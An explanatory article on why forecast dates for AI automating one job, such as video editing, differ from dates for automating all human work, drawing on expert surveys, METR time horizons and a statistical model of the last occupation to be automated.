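# Automating one job versus automating all human work: why the forecast dates differ

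## What counts as automating a job, and what counts as automating all work?

Forecast dates for "automation" can be far apart because they refer to different events. A forecaster can consistently expect artificial intelligence (AI) to edit videos within a few years and still put the automation of all work decades away. Video editing is one job, done at a computer. "All work" also includes nursing, plumbing, surgery and everything else people do for pay, so its date depends on the last job that machines learn to do. Forecasters also differ in what they mean by a machine being able to do a job, and in how much work they count as "all".

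### Tasks, jobs and occupations

Economists usually study automation task by task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the economist David Autor's 2013 definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Examples include moving an object, performing a calculation and, for a video editor, cutting an interview to three minutes. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does, with responsibility for the result. An occupation is a statistical category for jobs of the same kind. Much automation research takes its task lists from O*NET, a United States database that describes each occupation by its tasks and the skills they need.

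Estimates of how much work could be automated depend heavily on whether a study assesses whole occupations or individual tasks. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers which of 70 occupations machines could take over completely, used statistical regression to extend the answers to the rest of the economy, and put roughly half of US employment at high risk. In 2016 Arntz and colleagues reworked the analysis at the level of tasks and put the high-risk share at 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The two figures cover different countries, but according to Epoch AI, other task-based studies typically found a similar drop. Most occupations include some work that machines do well and some that they don't, so few look fully automatable.

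Even a complete list of tasks would not fully describe a job. Somebody also has to decide what to do next, handle cases no one foresaw, and answer for the result when the client is unhappy. An experienced worker also knows things about the project that appear on no list. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, explains why this matters for interpreting test results. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR adds that most real jobs involve dealing with other people and aiming at results that no algorithm can score.

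AI research is a current example. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's researchers now use coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs by themselves) throughout the day, often several at once. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Automation is also uneven across the tasks within this job, according to the company's November figures, which appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Agents completed 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations in which a model learns, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. An average over such tasks is weak evidence of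 whether the company could do without the researcher.

Older technologies changed jobs in a similar way. Epoch AI gives the examples of secretaries and software engineers, whose tasks technology has changed dramatically without eliminating the occupations. A secretary no longer retypes a letter to correct one line, and few software engineers write machine code. When a machine takes over a task, people rearrange the work around it, and the tasks still left to humans matter more. Some tasks disappear and new ones arise. Someone who correctly forecast in 1970 that machines would take over most of a secretary's tasks could still have been wrong to conclude that the job would disappear.

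### Feasibility, adoption and employment

The question "When will AI automate video editing?" can have three answers. The feasibility date is when machines could do the job, the adoption date is when employers use them for it, and the employment date is when fewer people hold the job. These dates may be years apart, and employment in a job may never fall even after machines can do it.

Most of the well-known forecasts concern feasibility. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". They counted an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers, even if no employer had bought such a machine and nobody had built one yet, so long as someone could. They counted a single task as feasible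 when one of the best-resourced laboratories could produce a system for it in less than a year if it chose to. They also asked respondents to ignore any aspect of work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

AI Futures, which regularly forecasts AI milestones, adopted a related convention in 2026. Its forecasters now give dates on the assumption that progress is as fast as is technically feasible, for instance without governments slowing it. They had not been clear about this before, and some had assumed it even though the group's supplementary material implied the opposite.

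Feasibility is hard to observe, although the concept is clear. Epoch AI warns that predictions of what machines could do "in principle" may differ vastly from what happens, because they leave out costs, incentives, regulation and the effort of reorganising work. Such predictions are also hard to prove wrong, because the best evidence that machines can do a task is that somebody has successfully used them to do it, and by then adoption has begun.

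In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a milestone called a "self-sufficient AI population", which deliberately depends on deployment. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply and robots they need, that could maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every human died. AI systems capable of running power stations would not meet the definition if humans still ran the stations. Cotra considers this an advantage because it makes people who disagree about the future of AI disagree about something visible.

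### What "can do the job" leaves open

Two people who consider only feasibility can still disagree about whether AI can do a video editor's job, because one has a beginner in mind and the other the best editor in the business. Grace and colleagues set the bar at "better" than human workers, without saying which workers. AI Futures uses top human experts as the bar for its broader milestone. Some studies use a much lower bar. In work from 2023 that Epoch AI reviewed, Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks by whether systems like ChatGPT could make them more than twice as fast, so the ratings measure whether AI can help workers rather than replace them.

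Cost is a separate condition, and the answer may depend on how much work the buyer wants. An AI can be cheaper than a person for the first small improvement and more expensive for later ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure METR has proposed for this, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a human and an AI cost the same for the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated, with what it called great uncertainty, that human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models then worked on the same problem with up to $10,000 each. The best two achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Developers have since released stronger models,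 so these amounts are already dated.

It is hard to judge a model's reliability from a single score. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could rely on the model for the first group if they could identify those tasks in advance, but otherwise they would have to check all of its work.

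Checking an AI's output is itself work. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. If an editor has to go through the raw footage to check that the AI hasn't dropped the best answer in an interview, the AI has made the editor faster, but the job is not yet fully automatable. The survey's definition excludes such cases with the word "unaided".

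AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a milestone for a single job, the Automated Coder (AC), as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To make that choice, the company would have to weigh quality, price, errors and supervision together. The bar is a little lower than full automatability, because a company could prefer AI alone to engineers alone and still gain something by keeping a few engineers for the tasks they still do better.

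### The larger milestones

Beyond single jobs, forecasters use several milestones that newspapers tend to treat as one. Two cover only cognitive labour, meaning work that people can do entirely through a computer. The first is the automation of most such labour, and FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares forecasts for it. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which AI Futures forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, and full automation of labour (FAOL), which concerns occupations. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the looser and more popular term for AI that can do almost everything, and OpenAI has its own definition of it.

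| Milestone | Definition | Does it cover physical work? | "Most" or "all"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cognitive labour (FutureSearch) | AI can do most purely cognitive labour with better quality, speed and cost than humans | No | Most |
| TED-AI (AI Futures) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | Virtually all |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | All tasks |
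| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation is fully automatable | Yes | All occupations |
| OpenAI's AGI (Planned Obsolescence) | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Not stated; the wording does not exclude it | Most |

The column on physical work matters most for a job like video editing. Video editing doesn't require a robot, so it falls within the cognitive milestones, which AI could reach while plumbers and surgeons still did work that no machine could do. AI Futures (2025) specifies in a footnote that TED-AI could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. It need not do all of them at once, since there may not be enough computing power to run that many copies. Such a system might still be unable to automate the other 5% of remote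 jobs, and it would be unable to automate nearly all jobs that require physical work.

HLMI and FAOL look almost identical, since an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues were surprised that their respondents put the two about 70 years apart, and do not know why.

The word "most" is also ambiguous. OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" could refer to hours, wages or the number of occupations, and each would give a different date. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that the commentator Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, basically met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed because the model could not yet do various useful things that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine. Cotra thinks expressions like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" are so abstract that readers interpret them very differently. This also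 makes forecasters harder to compare, and FutureSearch concedes that its shared definition is a bit of a stretch for some of the people on its chart.

### How forecasters state and support their dates

Most published dates are medians, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. A median alone doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is, and that uncertainty can be very large. Eli Lifland of AI Futures (2025), for instance, gave a median of mid-2032 for the Automated Coder, with a 10% chance that it would come by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. He has since moved the median earlier.

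Many recent forecasts use the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures how difficult a task the AI can manage, and the AI may finish much faster than the human did. Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) estimated that horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a program by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

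In reinforcement learning, an AI attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The method suits tasks whose results people can check easily and reliably, for example by running tests on a program. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

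On-the-job learning, or continual learning, means getting better at a particular job through experience, as when a new editor learns over several months what one client likes. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI agents were still worse at this than humans, which helped to explain why they had weaker results on long, open-ended projects even as they surpassed experts on one-off tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures is generally skeptical of claimed limits to current AI methods because he has seen one supposed limit after another overcome. But he named continual learning and the large amount of data AI needs to learn as two limits that seemed especially plausible to him.

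## How far apart do forecasters put the two dates?

The best-known forecasts of both dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Each time, AI researchers expected machines to be able to do every task decades before they could do every occupation. In 2023, they gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Some respondents also gave dates for single jobs, such as truck driving and surgery, which can be compared directly with the date for all jobs.

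### How the surveys work

The respondents are researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The questions have stayed very similar. Grace and colleagues drew on two conferences in 2022 and six venues in 2023, but researchers from the four added venues held similar opinions to the others, so the wider sample is unlikely to explain why the dates moved in 2023.

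Each respondent got either the question about every task (HLMI) or the question about every occupation (FAOL), at random. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the first and 774 the second. Two large, randomly assigned groups should hold similar views on average, so if their answers differ by decades, the difference between the questions is probably the cause.

Grace and colleagues also split respondents between two forms of the question. Half got the "fixed-probabilities" form, which asked how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the "fixed-years" form, which asked for the chance that it would happen within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Each person saw only one form throughout. The two forms should give the same result, but the fixed-years form consistently produces later dates. In 2023, the chance of HLMI reached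 50% after 34 years with the fixed-years form and after 17 years with the other. The published dates combine both halves.

To combine the responses, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three answers. Each curve starts at zero today and rises towards 100%. The researchers then averaged the curves year by year, and the headline date is the year the average reaches 50%. If one respondent's curve is at 80% in 2047 and another's is at 20%, the average for 2047 is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even.

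This method makes very late dates unreliable. The fitted curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view of a respondent who thinks machines will never do every job. The fixed-years half also answered only for the next 50 years. In 2016 the median person in that half gave FAOL a 3% chance within 50 years, so the year in which such a person would reach 50% depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

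The 2024 figures in the table below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest edition. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
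| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The FAOL date is much less stable than the HLMI date. It shifted later by 28 years between 2016 and 2022, then earlier by 48 years in a little over a year. Over the same periods, the HLMI date shifted by one year and then by 13. Since the question's wording barely changed, a FAOL date is probably accurate to within a few decades at best.

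The gap is also much smaller at low probabilities. The averaged 2023 forecasts gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, a gap of only ten years. A minority of respondents who expect fast progress at everything could account for both early dates, because a few high probabilities are enough to lift an average to 10%. The average reaches 50% only when people who expect slower progress also give fairly high probabilities, and they seem to expect a long wait between the two milestones.

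Researchers also disagree by decades about the date of HLMI alone. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that respondents who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. More than half of respondents still guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher.

### Single jobs and all jobs

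Respondents in the FAOL group first gave dates for four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then thought of an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and gave a date for it. They answered for all occupations last. The table shows simple medians from 2016, with no curve-fitting. The first three columns of figures come from the fixed-probabilities half and the last from the fixed-years half.

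| Milestone | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 20% |
| HLMI (every task) | 15 | 40 | 100 | 10% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 1% |
| FAOL (all occupations) | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0.01% |
| An occupation among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% |

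The median date for automating all occupations was 80 years later than the date for truck drivers and 60 years later than the date for surgeons. The same people gave all three dates under the same instructions, so a difference in wording between two groups cannot explain these gaps. The respondents expected the last job to be automated long after a typical one. In 2023, the dates for truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons were later than in 2016, while the date for AI researchers was earlier.

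Some of the medians are inconsistent with each other. The median was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for automating the AI researcher's job, but a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would also do the tasks that make up AI research. The same objection applies to the 50 years between HLMI and FAOL. AI Impacts points out that HLMI logically cannot come before FAOL if occupations are a subset of tasks. The exact wording makes the order even odder, because FAOL requires only that machines "could be built" to do each occupation, which is if anything a weaker condition than the one for HLMI.

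The two questions went to different random samples of AI researchers, so no individual respondent was necessarily inconsistent. The conflict between the samples' answers suggests that many researchers have no settled view of when machines will surpass people at everything, and that they form one in response to the question they are asked.

The FAOL group's own answers also conflict. Its median was 90 years for all occupations, but 100 years for an occupation among the last to become fully automatable. All occupations can't be fully automatable before the late one is, so if every respondent had been consistent, the median for all occupations would have been at least as late. Unless enough people skipped one of the questions to shift the medians, some respondents must have contradicted themselves. The difference is small next to the other gaps, and people who answer in round numbers about a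 century ahead are probably not calculating carefully.

### Why "every task" came so much earlier than "every occupation"

Grace and colleagues write that if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that the wording of the question changed the answer. They don't settle on a cause, but they note two other differences that might matter. Job questions came before the FAOL question, and an instruction about scientific progress came only before the HLMI question. Respondents may also have understood "task" and "occupation" in ways the survey did not intend. Each explanation has implications that can be compared with the published answers.

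The job questions may have made people think harder about what machines would find difficult. If so, FAOL dates should be earlier when the job questions are left out, and HLMI dates should be later when the same questions come first. The four named jobs are unlikely to have caused this alone. Three of them had earlier medians than HLMI, so a respondent who treated them as typical would have given an early date for all occupations. The question about one of the last occupations is a more likely cause. People had to look for the hardest job they could think of just before they answered for all jobs, and the medians for those two questions, 100 and 90 years, are close to each other and far from the rest. People in the HLMI group had no such prompt, and may have answered "every task" with fairly ordinary tasks in mind.

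The HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for wars, disasters or anything else that might stop research, which would make its dates later. A rough calculation shows that this can explain only a small part of the gap. In 2016 the median HLMI respondent in the fixed-years half gave a 30% chance within 40 years, assuming that science continued. The median FAOL respondent gave a 3% chance within 50 years, without that assumption. If both had the same event in mind and differed only because of possible disruption, the FAOL respondent must have put the chance that science continues at no more than 10%, since 10% of 30% is 3%. That seems unlikely, because the FAOL group also gave surgeons an even chance of becoming fully automatable within the same 50 years.

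Another possibility is that the word "occupation" makes people picture somebody at work. A surgeon has patients, colleagues and legal duties, which the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. If so, respondents should give a concrete job a later date than an abstract category that includes it, and they did put the AI researcher later than HLMI. Some may also have considered whether hospitals would let machines do the surgeon's job, although the instructions told them to ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same mistake when it describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But if the whole FAOL group had been thinking about adoption, they would probably have given truck drivers more than ten years.

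Respondents may also have read "task" narrowly, as a self-contained assignment with clear instructions. A job is more than a list of such assignments, so machines could do every task in this sense while people still held jobs. If respondents read it this way, the HLMI date should be fairly close to the dates for particular tasks, and the dates for some whole jobs should be later. Respondents did put the date for automating the job of AI researcher after the HLMI date. In 2023 they also gave machines at least even odds of being able to do 33 of 39 specific tasks within ten years, including folding laundry and coding an entire payment website.

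A separate set of questions in the survey supports the same reading. Grace and colleagues asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At that rate, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years the 2023 respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 years they gave for FAOL. The researchers who answered about HLMI may have been thinking of the kind of task their field works on.

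A variant of this explanation is that respondents took "task" to mean mental work and "occupation" to include manual work. If so, they should have put physical jobs after HLMI and desk jobs before it. The 2016 medians for the named jobs were the opposite, with truck drivers and surgeons before HLMI and AI researchers after it. Physical work could still explain part of the gap if respondents thought a manual trade would be among the last occupations to be automated.

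The narrow reading of "task" and the search for the hardest job fit the answers best, and the instruction about science fits worst. The surveys can't show which explanation is right, because the two questions differed in several ways at once. AI Impacts could learn a lot by asking a random half of the HLMI group the job questions first. According to Portfolio, the reason for the gap was still unclear in the 2024 edition, although differences in definition and wording may contribute. A headline that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" reports the answer to only one of two similar questions, and the answer to the other was 2116.

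### Newer forecasts for cognitive work

The surveys record what researchers believed when they answered. The answers from 2023 are three years old, and those from 2024 were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Portfolio adds that only about 10% of the 19,874 addresses invited in 2024 produced a response. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who see the newest systems first, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its sample.

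Most forecasts from 2026 leave out physical work, so they update the date for cognitive labour but have no counterpart to FAOL. One of the more carefully defined comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record at predicting world events. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

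The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees this century, the experts' overall chance of agreement by then is only 40%, half of 80%. It reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s. Agreement among the panel could also come some time after the system itself.

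This forecast is partly at odds with the AI Impacts survey. HLMI should on most counts be harder to reach than the institute's AGI, because it includes physical work, covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2024 put HLMI at 2042, while a panel questioned more than a year later put AGI at 2050. The choice of respondents and the form of the question seem to matter at least as much here as the definition.

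The panel's short-term forecasts suggest that its members underestimated the pace of progress. They also predicted the longest time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of 2026, at an 80% success rate rather than the usual 50%. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found the same tendency. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to expect the panel's dates for cognitive work to move earlier,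 though forecasters who misjudge the next year could still be right about 2050.

Other forecasters give earlier dates. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, in early 2026 prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. The definitions behind these estimates vary. FutureSearch's chart concerns most cognitive labour and tracks forecasts from a group of named forecasters and from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions.

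Most of these forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several moved later during 2025, including those of Metaculus, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone on the chart who updated a forecast chose an earlier date. FutureSearch links this to rapid progress at Anthropic. Its author says good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own next update, but admits to having a fair idea of it.

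Dates moved earlier again in the second half of the year. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. The forecasts moved much more in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group published the November update quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very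 unlikely that any would change the main conclusion.

The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone concerns one job. A company reaches it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) distinguishes this milestone from AI that can do all digital tasks. He sees a substantial chance of either in 2027. But he puts the chance that AI research is automated that year at somewhat under 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

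Under a loose definition, AGI may already exist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks the system was not trained for. About 22% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Just over half thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and doing "a wide range" of tasks is a much lower bar than doing every task.

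In these forecasts, AI research has moved further than any other job, from near the end of the expected order of automation to near the beginning. In 2016 the median survey respondent expected it to be automated in 50 years, by 2066, later than surgery and even HLMI. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to surpass human researchers in 2027, under a somewhat different definition, while surgery and construction still depend on people.

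## Why does the last job come so much later than a typical one?

Machines can do all jobs only once they can do the last one. If they could do a video editor's job in 2029, a teacher's in 2035 and a surgeon's in 2050, they could do all three only in 2050, and moving the editor's date to 2027 would make no difference. The last job's date is usually much later than a typical job's, even if a forecaster has no idea which job will be last. The gap depends most on how far apart the dates are and less on the number of jobs. It shrinks if the dates tend to be early or late together.

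### A worked example with 830 occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) covers about 830 occupations in the United States. As an illustration, suppose a forecaster gives each one a central automation date of 2035, with a standard deviation of five years. Suppose also that the dates are independent, so knowing one job's date doesn't help predict another's, and that they follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), so about two-thirds of them should fall between 2030 and 2040.

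On these assumptions, machines can do half of the occupations by 2035 and 90% by about 2041. The last occupation follows in about 2051, 16 years after the typical one.

The last job comes so late because even when each occupation is likely to be automatable, it is unlikely that all of them are. Max Grossmann shows that if each of n independent events has a chance F of happening by some year, the chance that all of them have happened by then is Fⁿ. In the example, each occupation has a 97.7% chance of being automatable by 2045, but the chance that all 830 are is only about one in 200 million, and on average 19 still need people. For an even chance that none is left, each occupation must have a 99.92% chance of being automatable. A bell curve reaches that level 3.14 standard deviations after its centre, or 15.7 years after it in this example.

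The number of occupations has a small effect. The multiplier is 1.50 for ten jobs, 2.46 for a hundred and 3.14 for 830. If statisticians split the same economy into 8,300 occupations, the multiplier would rise only to 3.76, and the last date would move from 2051 to 2054. Gwern's online essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* likewise finds that the average maximum of a set of random draws grows almost logarithmically with the number of draws. The spread has a much stronger effect, because the gap between the last occupation and the typical one is proportional to it. With a standard deviation of ten years, the last occupation would come 31 years after the typical one.

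### How correlation narrows the gap

Treating the dates as independent is unrealistic, because a better training method could bring forward the dates for hundreds of jobs at once, and a shortage of computer chips could delay them all. The correlation between the dates measures this connection. It is 0 if the dates are unrelated and 1 if any surprise about one job applies equally to every other.

With the same correlation between every pair of jobs, each date has two uncertain parts: a shift that all jobs share, and a deviation that belongs to one job alone. Aksomaitis and Burauskaitė-Harju (2009), in *The Moments of the Maximum of Normally Distributed Dependent Values*, use this split to reduce the correlated problem to the independent one, which Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, had also done. The shared shift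 moves the typical job and the last job by the same amount, so only the individual deviations separate them. The date of the last job is then approximately:

mean + SD × √(1 − correlation) × z

The mean is the central date for a typical job, SD is the standard deviation of each job's date, and the square root is the fraction of SD left after removing the shared shift. The last term, z, is the earlier multiplier, about 3.14 for the last of 830 jobs. With a correlation of 0.8, the square root is 0.45, so the standard deviation falls from five years to 2.2, and the last job comes only seven years after the typical one.

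| Occupations that machines can do | Independent dates | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2035 | 2035 |
| 90% | 2041 | 2038 |
| 99% | 2047 | 2040 |
| All 830 | 2051 | 2042 |

A high correlation doesn't make the forecaster more certain about when jobs will be automated. If progress is slower than expected, the typical job might be automated in 2039 or 2040 and the last in 2046 or 2047. It also doesn't remove differences between occupations that the forecaster already expects. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to replace truck drivers long before surgeons, and a surprise that moved both dates equally would not change that gap. The example gives every occupation the same central date, so it leaves out such differences.

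Nobody can measure the correlation between automation dates in advance, but AI models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests) offer some indirect evidence. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI combined 39 benchmarks into one capability score and found that it predicted a model's separate results very well. Another Epoch AI analysis found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.79 between benchmarks in different ones. Those figures are close to the 0.8 in the example, but Epoch AI warns that they come from few observations and depend on which models people happened to test. Scores also rise together because newer models with more computing power tend to be better at most things. Two scores can rise together for years while one stays far below human level, so the figures are weak evidence that the automation dates are close.

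Time horizons give a rough estimate of how far some kinds of work lag behind others. METR found similar exponential growth in several fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizon for its software and research tasks had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Work with a horizon a hundred times shorter would be 6.6 doublings behind, or about four years at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one. A thousandfold difference would mean a lag of three to six years. These lags are much shorter than the decades in the surveys, but the calculation assumes that every kind of work improves equally fast, and it leaves out work that nobody has found a way to test.

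### The same arithmetic inside one job

The date for automating a whole job depends on its last necessary task, just as the date for automating all jobs depends on the last job. Suppose a job has ten necessary tasks with independent dates, each with a central date of 2030 and a standard deviation of three years. In 2030, machines have an even chance of being able to do any given task, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to do all ten. The chance of being able to do all ten reaches 50% in about mid-2034.

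A video editor has to do everything the client pays for, and at least one of those tasks will probably take machines longer than cutting footage. Claims such as "video editing is just cutting footage" overlook these other tasks. Cutting footage may be the most visible part of the job, but even a good forecast for that task would probably be too early for the whole job. One forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expects many jobs, even some that people consider at high risk, to have "a surprisingly large long tail of tasks" that AI takes some time to learn.

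Project managers call the same problem "merge bias". *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of a building that can open only after its electrical and plumbing tests. If each test has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%, and a third such test lowers it to 22%. In 2011 GAO examined the schedule for a Coast Guard ship in which 57 separate lines of work led to one delivery milestone, and for which the programme's managers had listed only one risk.

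The calculation can also make a job look harder to automate than it is. The result depends on how finely the forecaster divides the job, and there is no natural point at which to stop dividing. The O*NET database lists "teach theories of economics" as one of an economist's tasks. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh break that task into recalling theories, preparing slides, understanding students' questions, grading problem sets and more. If a forecaster divided the ten-task job into 100 parts and kept the other assumptions, the forecast date would move from 2034 to 2037, although the job had not changed.

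The error there is to treat the parts as independent. An AI that can grade one problem set can probably grade the next. If machines can do nine of an editor's ten tasks, they are probably capable enough that the tenth is closer than it looks today. With a correlation of 0.8, the ten-task job would be automatable in about 2032, only two years after a typical task. Lengthening the list of requirements without reconsidering how closely they are related can make almost any achievement look remote.

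### "Most", "90%" and "all" are different forecasts

Someone who believed the independent version of the example would forecast 2035 for half of occupations, 2041 for 90% and 2051 for all of them. The last 10% takes longer than the 40% before it because the dates follow a bell curve, with most of them near the middle. Progress therefore looks fast near the middle and then seems to slow down, even if AI is improving as quickly as before.

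Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people attending three AI conferences in 2018 when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people were then paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave an even chance of reaching these levels in 10, 25 and 50 years. The same people answered all three questions, so the 40-year gap between the 50% and 99% forecasts can't come from a difference between groups. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave an answer that the researchers interpreted as "never" for 99% of tasks, compared with five for 50%.

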